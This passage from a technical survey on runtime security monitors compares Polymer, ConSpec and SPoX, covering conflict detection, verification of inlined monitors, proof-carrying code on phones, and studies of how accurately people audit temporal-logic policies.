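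These times were acceptable for installing an application, which happens once. They show that the method suits short rules about many possible addresses better than rules with large counters.

### Finding rules that contradict each other

Without its extra pair, the SPoX version of the running example is ambiguous, because `count` allows a message that `leak` forbids. *Disambiguating aspect-oriented security policies* (Jones and Hamlen, 2010) presents an algorithm that detects such conflicts. It combines three standard tests: whether a formula of true-or-false conditions has a solution, whether a set of linear inequalities has one, and whether any string matches a given pattern.

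Each of these problems corresponds to something a SPoX edge can contain. Pointcuts combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". State variables and iteration ranges lead to equations and inequalities. Method names and string arguments have to match patterns. For example, if one edge covers files whose names end in `.exe` and another covers files in `/temp/`, their patterns overlap because `/temp/setup.exe` matches both.

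In the running example, the values `s` = 0 and `r` = 1 satisfy the conditions of both `count` and `leak`. A program reaches this state by reading a private file before it sends anything. With the extra pair, `r` would have to be 0 and 1 at once, so the conditions have no solution and the conflict disappears.

Inequalities are especially useful for `forall`, because a tool does not have to write out the edges. Going through the 4.3 billion edges in the XNap policy once would take more than an hour at a million edges per second. With inequalities, the tool only has to look for a counter value that meets the conditions of both the download edge (between −2,147,483,646 and 2) and the violation edge (equal to 2). The value 2 meets both, so the edges overlap.

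Jones and Hamlen found in case studies that their analysis helped debug policies for several existing systems. Not every overlap is a mistake. The one in the XNap policy is harmless if the violation edge takes precedence, and others are harmless because they occur only in states that no run can reach. The policy's author therefore has to decide whether an overlap that a tool finds matters.

*Diagnosing Live Within-Policy Instruction Conflicts in LLM Agents with Witnessed Resolution Profiles* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) presents WIRE, a system that looks for conflicts in the written instructions given to AI agents. WIRE extracts individual rules from a prompt, encodes them as logical clauses and uses satisfiability checks to find pairs that may conflict. It then measures how language models respond when both rules apply. If WIRE extracts or encodes a rule incorrectly, the satisfiability checks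 may miss a real conflict or report one that the prompt does not contain.

### Can program analyzers handle policy code anyway?

Undecidability rules out a tool that works for every policy, but a tool might work for nearly all the policies people write. Few people would put an arbitrary program in a rule about e-mail, for example. In the Polymer class `LeakRule`, `hasRead` can only change from false to true and `sent` can only rise from 0 to 10. A program analyzer with suitable descriptions of the two abstract actions could infer these limits and construct the same automaton as for the ConSpec version.

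Researchers have also built analyzers for languages that allow more code than ConSpec does. *Static Conflict Detection for a Policy Language* (Trieu, Dockins and Tolmach, 2015) describes one for Suppl, a language whose policies respond to events with imperative code. The analyzer first lists every combination of actions that might be a conflict, such as both allowing and denying access. A solver then removes combinations that can never occur. A computer-checked proof shows that the solver never removes a real conflict, though the remaining list may contain false alarms.

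Hamlen and colleagues did something similar for whole Java programs. Their verifier, Cheko, checks programs after a rewriter has inserted a monitor, and rejects any that it cannot prove safe. They tested it with eight classes of policies on real applications. This is good evidence that analysis of Turing-complete code can be practical, but weaker evidence for analysis of policies written as code, because Cheko takes its policies from SPoX and so does not have to analyze arbitrary code in the policies themselves.

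Policies that need general data structures are harder to analyze, and the need for these structures is a main reason for writing policies as code. For Ray's daily cap on transfers, the monitor keeps a table of recipients and totals. Because such a table may grow without limit, many analyzers do not track each entry. They treat a lookup for one recipient as if it could return any total in the table. Such an analyzer could not prove that the policy enforces the cap for each recipient, even if the code is correct.

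An analyzer for general code must therefore be able to return "don't know" as well as "yes" or "no". An organization that writes its own policies can often simplify the code until the analyzer succeeds. Its policy writers are then in effect using a restricted language, but the restrictions depend on the analyzer and may change with its next version. With ConSpec's bounded types, policy writers know before they write a policy that an algorithm for the analysis exists, and they can estimate the number of states.

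This changes if the policy comes from someone else, as the chess game's contract does. A developer could, by accident or on purpose, supply a contract that the phone's analyzer cannot handle. The phone would then have to treat the inconclusive result as a failed match and insert a monitor. The owner's policy would still hold, but the phone would lose the benefit of checking the contract in advance.

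## Proving that the running monitor enforces the policy

The chess game's contract is useful to the phone's owner only if the game obeys it. The owner's own policy is likewise only a text until a tool turns it into a working monitor. To trust the result, the owner needs three claims to be true:

- *Mediation*: every event that the policy covers reaches the monitor.
- *Faithfulness*: the monitor makes the decisions that the policy text prescribes.
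- *Adequacy*: the policy text forbids the behavior that its author wanted to forbid.

A program can leak data if mediation, faithfulness or adequacy fails. If the rewriter overlooks a call to `Mail.send`, mediation fails. If it inserts the check but compares `sent` with 11 instead of 10, faithfulness fails. If the policy never mentions `Mail.sendAll`, adequacy fails, and data can leak even when the monitor works perfectly. The published theorems for Polymer, ConSpec and SPoX concern mediation and faithfulness. None establishes adequacy, because a proof can only refer to what somebody has written down.

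### Polymer: protecting the monitor from the program

The 2005 semantics of Polymer describes a small functional language instead of Java. A program in this language consists of a set of monitored functions, a memory, a policy and an untrusted application. The application can run a monitored function only by wrapping the call in an action and passing that action to the `invk` command. The rule for `invk` always queries the policy for a suggestion first, so mediation is built into the language.

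Bauer and colleagues proved that this language is type-safe, meaning that a well-typed program that has not finished can always take another step and is still well-typed afterward. Type safety helps keep the application from overwriting the monitor's variables or code, but it does not ensure that a policy forbids anything, because a policy that allows everything is as type-safe as the 1,800-line e-mail policy.

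In 2009, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker published a longer account, *Composing Expressive Runtime Security Policies*, which proves that the monitor intercepts every security-relevant action of the untrusted program. They called this property uncircumventability. Like type safety, it is proved for the formal model. In the real system, interception also depends on the rewriter inserting its calls in the right places in Java bytecode, and on the engineer's list of relevant methods.

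Working through the 2005 semantics revealed two corner cases. One is that the policy must be initialized before it can make decisions, and until then a trivial policy accepts everything. Bauer and colleagues call this gap in mediation unavoidable. It is narrow because the application has not started yet, so only the policy's own initialization code can run unmonitored.

The other case concerns errors in policy code. If a policy causes a null-pointer error and does not catch it, the error passes into the application, which may catch it and carry on. If the error occurs in `query`, the event has not happened yet, but if it occurs in `result`, the event is over and the policy may have missed an update to its state. Bauer and colleagues suggest wrapping the whole policy in another policy that catches such errors.

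### ConSpec: comparing the monitor with a ghost

For ConSpec, Aktug and colleagues began with an idealized monitor that runs alongside the program as a separate automaton. They proved that it allows exactly those executions of the original program whose events the policy accepts, which makes it both sound and transparent in Ligatti's terms. An inlined monitor is harder to reason about because it is ordinary bytecode mixed into a program that somebody else wrote.

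One solution is to annotate the program with a second monitor that never runs. Its state consists of *ghost variables*, which exist only in the annotations. The annotations have two levels.

At level I, the annotations update the ghost state at each relevant call or return, following the policy's transition function δ. They also assert that the ghost state is defined before each relevant call. If the policy forbids an event, δ has no value for it, so the ghost state becomes undefined and the assertion is false. A program whose level I assertions hold in every execution therefore obeys the policy, even if it contains no monitor. For example, a game that never sends messages satisfies the level I annotations for any limit on messages.

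Level II adds the assertion that the real monitor's variables equal the ghost variables before each relevant call and at the beginning and end of every method. A program that meets this condition contains a working monitor for the policy. Between these points, the two sets of variables may differ while the monitor updates its state, but only within one method, so a checker can examine each method separately. Aktug and colleagues knew of no general-purpose inliner that breaks the condition.

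The sketch below illustrates the check with the leak rule. The program's own variable, `real`, and its counterpart in the annotations, `ghost`, both record whether the program has read private data.

```
                                  // known: real = ghost
if (real) exit();
   [ghost update: undefined if ghost is true, otherwise unchanged]
                                  // required: real = ghost
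open the connection
```

The checker works backward. For each instruction, it computes the *weakest precondition*, the least that must be true beforehand to guarantee what is required afterward.

1. Just before the connection opens, `real` must equal `ghost`.
2. Before the ghost update, `ghost` must therefore be false and equal to `real`. If it were true, it would become undefined, and no value of a Java variable equals "undefined".
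3. Before the `if`, there are two cases. If `real` is true, the program exits and nothing more is required. If `real` is false, `ghost` must be false too.
4. The known condition, `real = ghost`, guarantees this, so the check succeeds.

Without the `if`, the checker would reject the program because it would need `ghost` to be false from the start, which `real = ghost` does not guarantee. It would also reject a program that failed to set `real` after a private read, because only `ghost` would change.

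This calculation is mechanical because ConSpec updates contain no loops. Each assignment causes a substitution in the formula, and each guard splits the formula into cases, so the checker reaches the start of the inserted code after a fixed number of steps. For a loop, it would need an invariant that holds on every pass, and no algorithm can find a suitable one for every loop. PSLang updates may contain loops, which is one reason Aktug and colleagues based their work on ConSpec.

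Mediation holds here only under some assumptions. Aktug and colleagues treat each call to a library method as a single step and ignore any calls made inside it. If a library method `Files.export` called `Mail.send` internally, a policy that mentions only `Mail.send` would not apply to the export. They also exclude Java reflection, which lets a program choose a method by name at run time, because a checker could no longer recognize the relevant calls.

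### Proofs that a phone can check

If the phone inserts the monitor, the phone's owner has to trust its rewriter, but if the developer inserts it, the owner needs evidence that the developer did so correctly. *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* (Dam and Lundblad, 2010) has the developer supply a proof of this along with the program. This approach, called *proof-carrying code*, relies on proofs usually being much easier to check than to find.

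The developer's tool inserts a monitor for the contract and writes an assertion for every instruction. The phone then builds its own ghost monitor from the contract, adds it to the program, and checks that each assertion follows from its neighbors. A dishonest developer cannot cheat by weakening the assertions, because the phone compares the program with its own ghost monitor. The phone must still compare the contract with the phone owner's policy, which is the matching problem from the previous section.

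Most of the program needs no detailed analysis. The monitor keeps its state in a static field of a class that cannot be extended, and only one kind of bytecode instruction can write to such a field. The phone therefore only has to confirm that no such instruction outside the inserted code refers to the monitor's field. The rest of the instruction set could change without affecting the verification method.

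Dam and Lundblad proved that a program with a valid proof obeys its contract, and formalized the argument in Coq, software that checks mathematical proofs. They also showed that their tool can produce a proof for any program it has rewritten, in time polynomial in the size of the program and the contract. Their theorem that the phone can check these proofs in polynomial time covers only contracts whose data types have no difficult equations between expressions, since deciding whether two arithmetic formulas always agree can be hard or even impossible.

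They tried the system on two phone applications. MobileJam, which reports traffic jams, may connect only to one Yahoo address. The game Snake, which can submit scores to a server, may not send data after reading from the phone's memory.

| | MobileJam | Snake |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant calls | 4 | 2 |
| Original size | 428.0 KB | 43.7 KB |
| Added by the monitor | 4.8 KB | 1.1 KB |
| Added by the proof | 20.6 KB | 2.6 KB |
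| Inserting the monitor, on a computer | 10.1 s | 8.6 s |
| Generating the proof, on a computer | 4.7 s | 0.8 s |
| Checking the proof, on a phone | 0.098 s | 0.117 s |

The proofs made the programs 5 or 6 percent larger, and a Sony Ericsson W810i phone checked each in about a tenth of a second. The test covered only two applications, both with very simple policies, but the check is clearly fast enough for a device of that period.

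The developer may also optimize the monitor for speed at some calls and for size at others, because the phone checks only the result. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider built the earlier Mobile system for Microsoft's .NET platform in 2006, and it depends on one way of inserting the monitor. Its rewriter adds type annotations that describe how the program's actions change the security state, and a type checker uses them to confirm that the program is safe. The types also ensure that the program performs security-relevant actions only on objects it has first "unpacked", so the checker can identify where each object's state can change. Mobile enforces policies on individual objects, while Dam and Lundblad's system enforces policies on whole sessions. Hamlen and colleagues later called type checking efficient and elegant, but noted that Mobile could not handle patterns whose match depends on values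 known only at run time, which SPoX policies often contain.

### What threads change

These proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time. If it runs several threads, more than one can pass the same check before any of them raises the counter, as with the chess contract. The usual remedy is a lock, which lets only one thread at a time use the monitor's variables.

Without locks, a Java thread may see an outdated value of a variable that another thread has already changed. Locks force the threads to exchange current values, so some outcomes that were possible in the original program can no longer occur, even though the policy may allow them. Dam and colleagues conclude that an inlined monitor with locks is generally not transparent, since it does not preserve all acceptable behavior.

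Dam and colleagues propose a weaker condition, *strong conservativity*. Every complete run of the monitored program must be either an acceptable run of the original program or a run of the original that the monitor cut off at the point of violation. Such a monitor adds no behavior and never halts the program too early, but it may make some acceptable runs impossible. They prove that an example inliner has this property. The loss of runs seems minor, because few programmers want their threads to work with outdated values.

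Extending the phone's proof checker to threads was still work in progress in 2010. Each assertion has to remain true whatever the other threads do, so it may refer only to variables whose locks the current thread holds. Dam and Lundblad say the monitor can either keep its lock during the relevant call or release it so that other threads can continue. If it releases the lock, a program can exceed the chess contract's intended limit. The monitor is still faithful, because the contract's automaton accepts several calls in a row before the first one returns.

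### Cheko: checking the program after rewriting

Many monitoring tools follow the aspect-oriented approach, in which the policy itself contains advice, the code to be inserted into the program. Hamlen and colleagues object that a verifier for such a tool can prove that the advice is in the right places, but not that it enforces the intended policy. Their verifier, Cheko, checks the rewritten Java program against a SPoX policy, which contains no code, without assuming that the advice is correct.

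Cheko also receives hints from the rewriter. The hints identify the program variables that store the policy's state and mark the stretches of code where those variables may temporarily not match that state. The hints do not have to be trusted either, because a wrong one can slow Cheko down or make it reject a safe program but cannot make it accept an unsafe one. In unmarked code, Cheko only checks that no relevant events occur and that the monitor's variables do not change. In marked code, it follows every possible path and records what must be true of the variables at each point.

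For the limit of ten e-mails, the rewriter inserts lines 1 to 5 before each send:

```
1  if (s >= 0 && s <= 9)
2      temp = s + 1;
3  if (s == 10)
4      exit();
5  s = temp;
6  Mail.send();
```

Let *p* be the policy's count of messages. Cheko must prove that *p* is never 10 when the program reaches line 6, and that *p*, `s` and `temp` are equal again afterward. It assumes only that they are equal at the start.

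Line 1 creates two cases. If `s` is between 0 and 9, line 2 makes `temp` one larger than `s`, and the test in line 3 cannot succeed. Otherwise, `temp` remains equal to `s`, and the test succeeds when `s` is 10. The program then exits, so Cheko can exclude that value from then on. Line 5 copies `temp` into `s`.

At line 6, Cheko considers the policy's two edges as well as the possibility that neither applies. This gives six combinations:

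| Situation just before the send | Edge `count` (*p* from 0 to 9) | Edge `10emails` (*p* = 10, violation) | No edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* is from 0 to 9; `s` and `temp` equal *p* + 1 | Possible: *p* rises by one | Impossible | Impossible |
| *p* is below 0 or above 10; `s` and `temp` equal *p* | Impossible | Impossible | Possible: *p* stays the same |

Both violations are impossible, and all three values are equal in the two remaining combinations, so Cheko accepts the program. Without lines 3 and 4, the second row would include *p* = 10, so the violation would be possible and Cheko would reject the program.

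*p* always stays between 0 and 10, but Cheko can prove the code safe without using this fact. It assumes only that the variables agree, which keeps the analysis short because Cheko can treat each marked stretch separately, without considering how many messages the program sent earlier.

Hamlen and colleagues proved that no program Cheko accepts can violate its policy. The theorem covers both mediation and faithfulness because Cheko finds relevant events itself rather than relying on the rewriter. The proof models the verification method for a core language of five bytecode instructions. Cheko itself is about 14,300 lines of Prolog and Java, and a programming error there could make it accept an unsafe program. The theorem also concerns only soundness. Cheko would accept a rewritten program that exits immediately, because a program that does nothing cannot break the ten-email rule.

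### Results on real programs

Hamlen and colleagues tested Cheko on 25 combinations of program and policy, using 24 Java programs, among them text editors, e-mail clients, file-sharing programs and a medical database. The policies included limits on e-mails and login attempts, bans on saving executable files, rules against malicious database commands, and the leak rule.

Cheko at first rejected six of the 25 programs because of a flaw in SPoX's rewriter, which had placed its checks inside the range covered by the original programs' general exception handlers. If a check caused an exception, control could jump to the program's handler and skip the rest of the check, leaving the monitor's variables inconsistent with the policy. Hamlen and colleagues edited the rewritten bytecode by hand to move the checks out of the handlers' range, and Cheko then accepted all six.

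This flaw is the strongest evidence for checking a rewriter's output. It affected almost a quarter of the test cases, in a tool written by specialists in such monitors. Ordinary testing could easily miss it because it matters only when an exception occurs during a check.

Verification took between 35 seconds and about three hours on a laptop, with a median of 11 minutes. WebGoat, a web application with deliberate security holes, took the longest at 181 minutes. Cheko spent only two of those minutes on model checking, the step in which it compares possible program states with the policy. Hamlen and colleagues attribute much of the overhead to engineering details, such as switching between separate modules. Even so, Cheko took far longer than the phone, which took a tenth of a second. The programs and machines differ too much for a precise comparison, but part of the reason is that Cheko has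 to work out facts that Dam and Lundblad's developer supplies as a proof.

Cheko also has limits that affect the choice of policy. It cannot verify a monitor that stores the state of objects in a hash table, which is the usual way to look up values by key, because its formulas cannot express how hash tables work. A monitor for Ray's daily cap on transfers to each recipient would typically use one. Cheko also handles only single-threaded programs, and it rejects programs that use reflection to write to fields in a class that holds the monitor's state.

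### Comparing the trusted bases

A separate verifier changes which parts of the system may contain mistakes without endangering the guarantee.

| System | Must be correct | May contain mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Polymer | The policy's Java code, the policy compiler, the Java compiler, the rewriter and the policy manager | The monitored program |
| ConSpec with Dam and Lundblad's proofs | The policy, the contract matcher and the phone's proof checker | The monitored program, the developer's rewriter and the proof generator |
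| Mobile | The policy and the type checker | The monitored program and the rewriter |
| SPoX with Cheko | The policy and the verifier | The monitored program, the rewriter, its hints and any advice |

All four also depend on the software that runs the program, such as the Java virtual machine.

The reduction in code can be large. Hamlen and colleagues point out that the inliner of S3MS, the European project behind ConSpec, has more than 900,000 lines of Java if one includes the AspectJ system it builds on. Cheko is about one sixtieth of that size, but more than three times as long as SPoX's own rewriter was in 2008.

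A verifier therefore has two advantages over a small rewriter that matter more than its size. If the owner runs both tools, an unsafe program gets through only when the rewriter makes an error and the verifier misses it. Developers can also improve the rewriter, or write a monitor by hand, without having to prove anything about the new version. If the rewritten program comes from a stranger, the owner loses the first advantage and must rely on the verifier alone.

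The edges of a SPoX policy have to be trusted too, which weakens the objection that ConSpec's guards belong to the trusted base. The objection is stronger against advice, which can contain loops, call other methods and change the program's data.

### Faithful monitors for faulty policies

A verified monitor enforces mistakes in the policy as reliably as the rest of it. In one of the case studies, Hamlen and colleagues wanted the e-mail client JVMail to encrypt each message, log it and then send it, in that order. Their 2011 report prints a simplified SPoX policy for this. It has two variables, `encrypted` and `logged`, which both start at 0:

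| Event | Required values | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt | `encrypted` = 0, `logged` = 0 | `encrypted` becomes 1 |
| Log | `encrypted` = 1, `logged` = 0 | `logged` becomes 1 |
| Send | `encrypted` = 1, `logged` = 1 | `encrypted` becomes 0 |

Nothing sets `logged` back to 0. When the program tries to encrypt its second message, `logged` is still 1, which the policy treats as a violation. Under the printed policy, the client can therefore send only one message per run. Cheko would correctly accept a monitor that enforces this limit, because the monitor does exactly what the policy requires.

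The policy is also too lenient because it checks the order of the three calls but not their arguments, so a program could encrypt one text and send another.

One of Dam and Lundblad's example contracts has a similar weakness. The contract is meant to let a program send files over Bluetooth only at the user's direct request. It stores the name of the last file the user approved and allows the program to send only that file. But it never clears the name afterward, so a single request lets the program send the file any number of times.

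Automatic analysis can help here, although it cannot determine what the policy's author intended. A tool that searched the four possible states of the JVMail policy would immediately find that no run contains two messages, but only if someone had it check whether the client can send a second message.

### Can anyone prove policy code correct?

These results might suggest that proofs of correct enforcement are possible only for restricted languages. The argument has four premises, some of which Aktug's and Hamlen's groups state explicitly:

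1. Proving a monitor correct requires a separate statement of which runs are acceptable.
2. If the policy is program code, the code is the only such statement.
3. Even with a separate statement, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it complies.
4. Policies change too often for people to prove each new version by hand.

Therefore, the argument concludes, nobody can prove that a policy written as code is correct.

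Every policy language needs a separate statement. Comparing a SPoX policy with itself does not show that the policy is adequate, as the JVMail example demonstrates. In a restricted language, the policy text can at least serve as the specification for the monitor. A Polymer policy is already the code that makes the decisions, so proving that the system executes this code correctly reveals little about which runs the policy allows.

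Someone who writes policy code can also write a specification. Hamlen and colleagues did this for JVMail. They inserted the calls for encryption and logging by hand, as an imperative policy might, and then used Cheko to prove that the result satisfied a separate SPoX policy. They did the same for a file system that must consult the user before deleting a file. The specification can be much simpler than the code. For example, it can require the program to encrypt a message before sending it, without describing how encryption works.

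Undecidability does not rule out a proof for a particular program, such as the Polymer class `LeakRule`. Suppose its specification allows no message after a private read and at most ten messages in total. The proof relies on an invariant: `hasRead` is true if the manager has allowed a private read, and `sent` is the number of messages it has allowed, which is never more than ten. This is true at the start, and three cases show that it stays true:

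- At a private read, `query` returns OK, and `accept` sets `hasRead` to true before the read takes place.
- At a message, `query` returns Halt if `hasRead` is true or `sent` is 10. Otherwise, `sent` is at most 9, and `accept` raises it by one.
- Any other event leaves both variables unchanged.

A message can therefore go out only if no private read has occurred and fewer than ten messages have gone out before it. This proof would take a programmer a few minutes. It assumes that the two abstract actions match the right methods, that the manager calls `accept` correctly, and that events occur one at a time.

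Trying to prove a policy correct can also expose mistakes in it. For example, a proof for the daily cap would fail until the author guarded against integer wraparound. Cheko's formulas also model this wraparound.

The objection about changing policies is the strongest of the four, but it concerns how much work the proofs take. Hamlen and colleagues point out that in areas such as web advertisement security, policies change rapidly in response to new attacks, and a proof about one version of the advice soon becomes obsolete. This hardly matters for a short policy that rarely changes, but it would be a serious burden for Polymer's 1,800-line e-mail policy. Someone would first have to decide what the policy should guarantee, and then find invariants for all the code that affects those guarantees. Each later edit could invalidate part of that work.

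With ConSpec, a proof about the rewriter covers every policy in the language, so a new version of a policy needs no new proof of faithfulness. If the policy's intended guarantees are stated separately and can be written in ConSpec's matchable subset, a tool can compare the policy with them by language inclusion. Someone who writes the policy as code can get the same assurance, but may have to supply the invariants by hand each time the code changes.

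## What a human reviewer can establish by reading a policy

Even when a monitor provably enforces its policy, somebody still has to decide whether it is the right policy. *Policy auditing* means finding out, by reading a policy and querying it with tools, what it permits, what changed between versions, and whether it matches the intention behind it. Unlike a review of logs, which record only past runs, an audit also has to cover runs that haven't happened. If a program leaks files only on the last day of the year, its log shows no leak until then, but a reviewer could see in January that the policy allows it.

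### The case for declarative text

Sridhar and Hamlen, in *Flexible In-lined Reference Monitor Certification*, call a policy that contains advice a recipe for transforming code. A reviewer can judge such a policy only together with the program it transforms, but can compare a declarative policy directly with what it is meant to enforce.

Restricted languages also rule out hidden side effects. A ConSpec guard cannot change the state, so a reviewer can find out when `hasRead` becomes true by looking only at the assignments to it. In Polymer's 1,800-line e-mail policy, any line may call a Java method that has side effects. A careful programmer can avoid hidden side effects in Polymer, as in the class `LeakRule`, but the reviewer still has to check each policy for them.

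A reviewer can often check one rule at a time. For example, they can understand the ConSpec clause for file reads before reading the clause for messages.

### Mistakes in two short policies

Jones and Hamlen's 2009 case studies are a useful test of these arguments because both policies are short, declarative and free of advice. Both still had problems:

| Policy | Problem | What a reviewer needs in order to notice it |
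|---|---|---|
| Columba | It blocks every file name that contains `.exe`, such as `notes.exe.txt`, and not only names that end in it | The policy text and the stated intention |
| Columba | It allows other dangerous file types | A list of file types that can carry malware |
| Columba | It probably misses some methods that reach files | Thorough knowledge of Java's libraries |
| Columba | It disables the spell-checker | Knowledge of how Columba works, or a trial run |
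| XNap | It counts uploads that the user queues and then cancels | Knowledge of what XNap's upload method does |
| XNap | It forgets its count after a restart | Knowledge of how long SPoX keeps its state |

Jones and Hamlen reported all of these except the first. A reader could find the first from the policy and its description alone (in the group's 2012 policy against saving executable files, the pattern matches only the end of the name), but the other five depend on facts outside the policy text.

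The case studies cannot show whether policies with advice would have had more mistakes. Hamlen and colleagues later wrote that past case studies had shown that advice is extremely difficult to write correctly, but the source they cited was Jones and Hamlen (2010), the paper on detecting conflicts between rules. Its case studies are evidence that mistakes occur in such policies, but weaker evidence that people make fewer mistakes in declarative rules.

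### How accurately people read temporal logic

Most controlled studies of reading formal rules use *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes runs with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". In LTL, the leak rule is

always (private read → always not send),

where the arrow means "if … then".

The first of these studies, *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022), began after two researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake when introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who had some knowledge of LTL, noticed it. The study tested students in a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. When translating formulas into English, 57 students got 23 percent of their answers wrong, a later group of 11 students got 24 percent wrong, and 29 researchers got 15 percent wrong. Writing formulas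 from English descriptions was harder, with both groups of students getting 47 percent wrong and the researchers 28 percent.

When writing formulas, people most often left out an "always". Without its outer "always", the leak rule would apply only to runs that begin with a private read. Without the inner one, it would forbid only an event that is both a read and a send, so in practice it would forbid nothing. Both faulty versions still look like a rule about reading and sending.

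Readers also had trouble with "until". In LTL, "no message until the user approves" requires the user to approve eventually, so a program violates the rule if the user never approves, even if it never sends anything. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 later ones missed this requirement when they translated formulas into English. The difference matters for enforcement because the weaker reading is a safety property and the official one is not. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates another confusion, over whether the first condition must become false when the second becomes true. LTL does not require this.

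A larger study, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, collected more than 3,000 answers. It included a task closer to testing, in which participants saw a formula and one run and decided whether the run satisfied the formula. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers:

| Participants | Matching a run | Describing a formula | Writing a formula |
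|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students in a course on self-programming agents, over two years | 2–3% | 16% | 21–25% |
| 24 people from a research symposium on temporal logic | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 engineering students before a lecture on LTL | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 engineering students after the lecture | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between the rows mean little. But in every group, matching a given run was easiest and writing a formula was hardest. Fewer than half of the 24 researchers from the symposium called themselves knowledgeable about the finite-run version of LTL that the survey used.

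### Checking a rule against its purpose

A person can translate a rule correctly but fail to notice that it allows something harmful. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this with signal temporal logic, a form of temporal logic that includes time limits and numerical conditions. The 62 participants came from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. Each saw 30 combinations of a starting position in a capture-the-flag game and a rule for the blue team's moves. For each combination, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could obey the rule.

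Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average. Half of the rules were valid, meaning that every permitted plan won, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 percent. Participants leaned toward that answer, and were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss. In a security review, wrongly judging a rule valid is the worse error, because the reviewer approves a policy that allows something it should prevent.

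Siu and colleagues showed participants some rules as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, though participants tended to prefer the English. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that had claimed temporal logic was interpretable for people, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors.

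Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to improve these results by making people work through examples. The 55 participants judged whether rules were valid or invalid, so guessing would have scored 50 percent. Some had to draw three winning routes that obeyed a rule before calling it valid, or one losing route before calling it invalid. This roughly doubled the time they took but did not significantly improve accuracy. The control group scored 62 percent, those who drew routes scored 66 percent, and those who also had a monitor check their routes against the rule scored 67 percent.

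People who called an invalid rule valid had often drawn correct examples of winning routes, which suggests that they understood the rule well enough to follow it but did not find the route that led to a loss. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and looked for ways it could get caught. A policy reviewer can similarly assume that the program is trying to leak data and look for a way the policy would let it.

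Some results are more favorable. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*, a 2025 paper on a tool called ASQ-IT, reports that people without training in logic were good at interpreting and formulating temporal-logic queries through a guided interface, although some struggled with the syntax for constraints. This is good evidence that an interface can make formal queries usable, but weaker evidence that people can audit a policy, because asking what an agent did in a particular kind of situation is easier than deciding whether a rule has any harmful exception.

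*SpecSyn* (2026) reports that 17 graduate students rated machine-written program specifications about the same as the reference versions, both for clarity and for how well they captured a program's purpose. But the students did not have to find mistakes in the specifications, and Siu's participants preferred a format that did not help them.

These experiments do not settle how well people read ConSpec or SPoX, because none of them used either language or compared declarative rules with Java code. An explicit automaton avoids some of the difficulties of LTL, such as misreading "until". But a reviewer must still consider every run the policy allows, which participants in the capture-the-flag experiments found hardest.

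### Familiar code and unfamiliar notation

Most programmers can already read `if (hasRead || sent == 10)`, but they have to learn what `(nodes "s" i,i+1)` means. Polymer uses Java partly for this reason. Reviewers who know Java may therefore understand a short Polymer policy better than its SPoX equivalent, at least at first.

A policy written in a familiar language can also behave in ways its syntax doesn't show. To understand `LeakRule`, a Java programmer has to know that the manager may call `query` more than once for an event, and that it calls `accept` before the event takes place.

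English words cause similar problems. Electrum, a modeling language with LTL operators, used `after` to mean "in the next state". Some students wrote formulas of the form "red after not red", as they would in English, but the operator took only one condition, on its right. Electrum treated the gap before `after` as "and" without warning, so it accepted the formula with a different meaning. Greenman and colleagues renamed the operator `next_state` in later surveys, which seemed to help, and the maintainers of the related language Alloy agreed to change how it treats such gaps.

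A fair comparison would have to separate the effect of the notation from the effect of the reader's experience with it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) plans such an experiment for two specification languages, Lean and the much less common CTT. Software engineers who know neither language will answer questions about specifications in both, as will language models. Some specifications will contain a deliberate error to detect readers who answer from memory instead of reading the text. The same design would work for a policy written in both Java and ConSpec.

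### Defaults and the order of rules

A policy's meaning also depends on what happens to events that no rule mentions. This version of the leak rule lists only what the program may do, in the style of Hamlen and Jones's first SPoX paper:

```
(state name="r")
(edge name="before"            ; no private read yet
  (not (call "Files.readPrivate"))
  (nodes "r" 0,0))
(edge name="read"              ; the first private read
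  (call "Files.readPrivate")
  (nodes "r" 0,1))
(edge name="after"             ; anything except sending
  (not (call "Mail.send"))
  (nodes "r" 1,1))
```

If the program tries to send a message after a private read, no edge matches. The 2008 definition treats this as a violation, so the policy works. Under the 2012 definition, the event leaves the state unchanged and the program may continue. The policy therefore forbids nothing under the 2012 definition, because it never uses the violation symbol `#`.

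The reverse mistake, reading a 2012 policy under the 2008 rule, is easier to notice. The ten-email policy from 2012 has edges only for sending messages, so under the 2008 rule it would stop the program at its first event of any other kind. A reviewer who knows only one version of SPoX could read every line of a policy written for the other version correctly and still misunderstand the policy.

ConSpec has two defaults. It ignores a method that no clause mentions, but if a clause exists and none of its guards is true, the event is a violation. The order of the guards matters as well. Suppose an author wants backup copies of messages not to count toward the limit of ten, and adds one line to the running example:

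```
BEFORE Mail.send(string recipient, string text)
PERFORM
  recipient.beginsWith("backup@") -> { skip; }     // new
  !hasRead && sent < 10 -> { sent = sent + 1; }
```

Because the new line comes first, it exempts backup copies from the limit, as intended. If it came second, the first ten backup copies would use up the limit for ordinary mail. A reviewer who sees only the added line cannot tell which will happen.

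More seriously, the line does not check `hasRead`, so wherever it is placed, a program that has read a private file can send it to `backup@attacker.example`. A reviewer who asks only whether backup copies work will probably miss this.

### What tools add to reading

Tests that use ordinary recipients would not reveal the new leak. The run *send, read, send* still stops where it should, and the eleventh ordinary message is still a violation. To catch the leak, a test would have to send a backup copy after a private read, and someone who thought of that case would probably have written the guard correctly.

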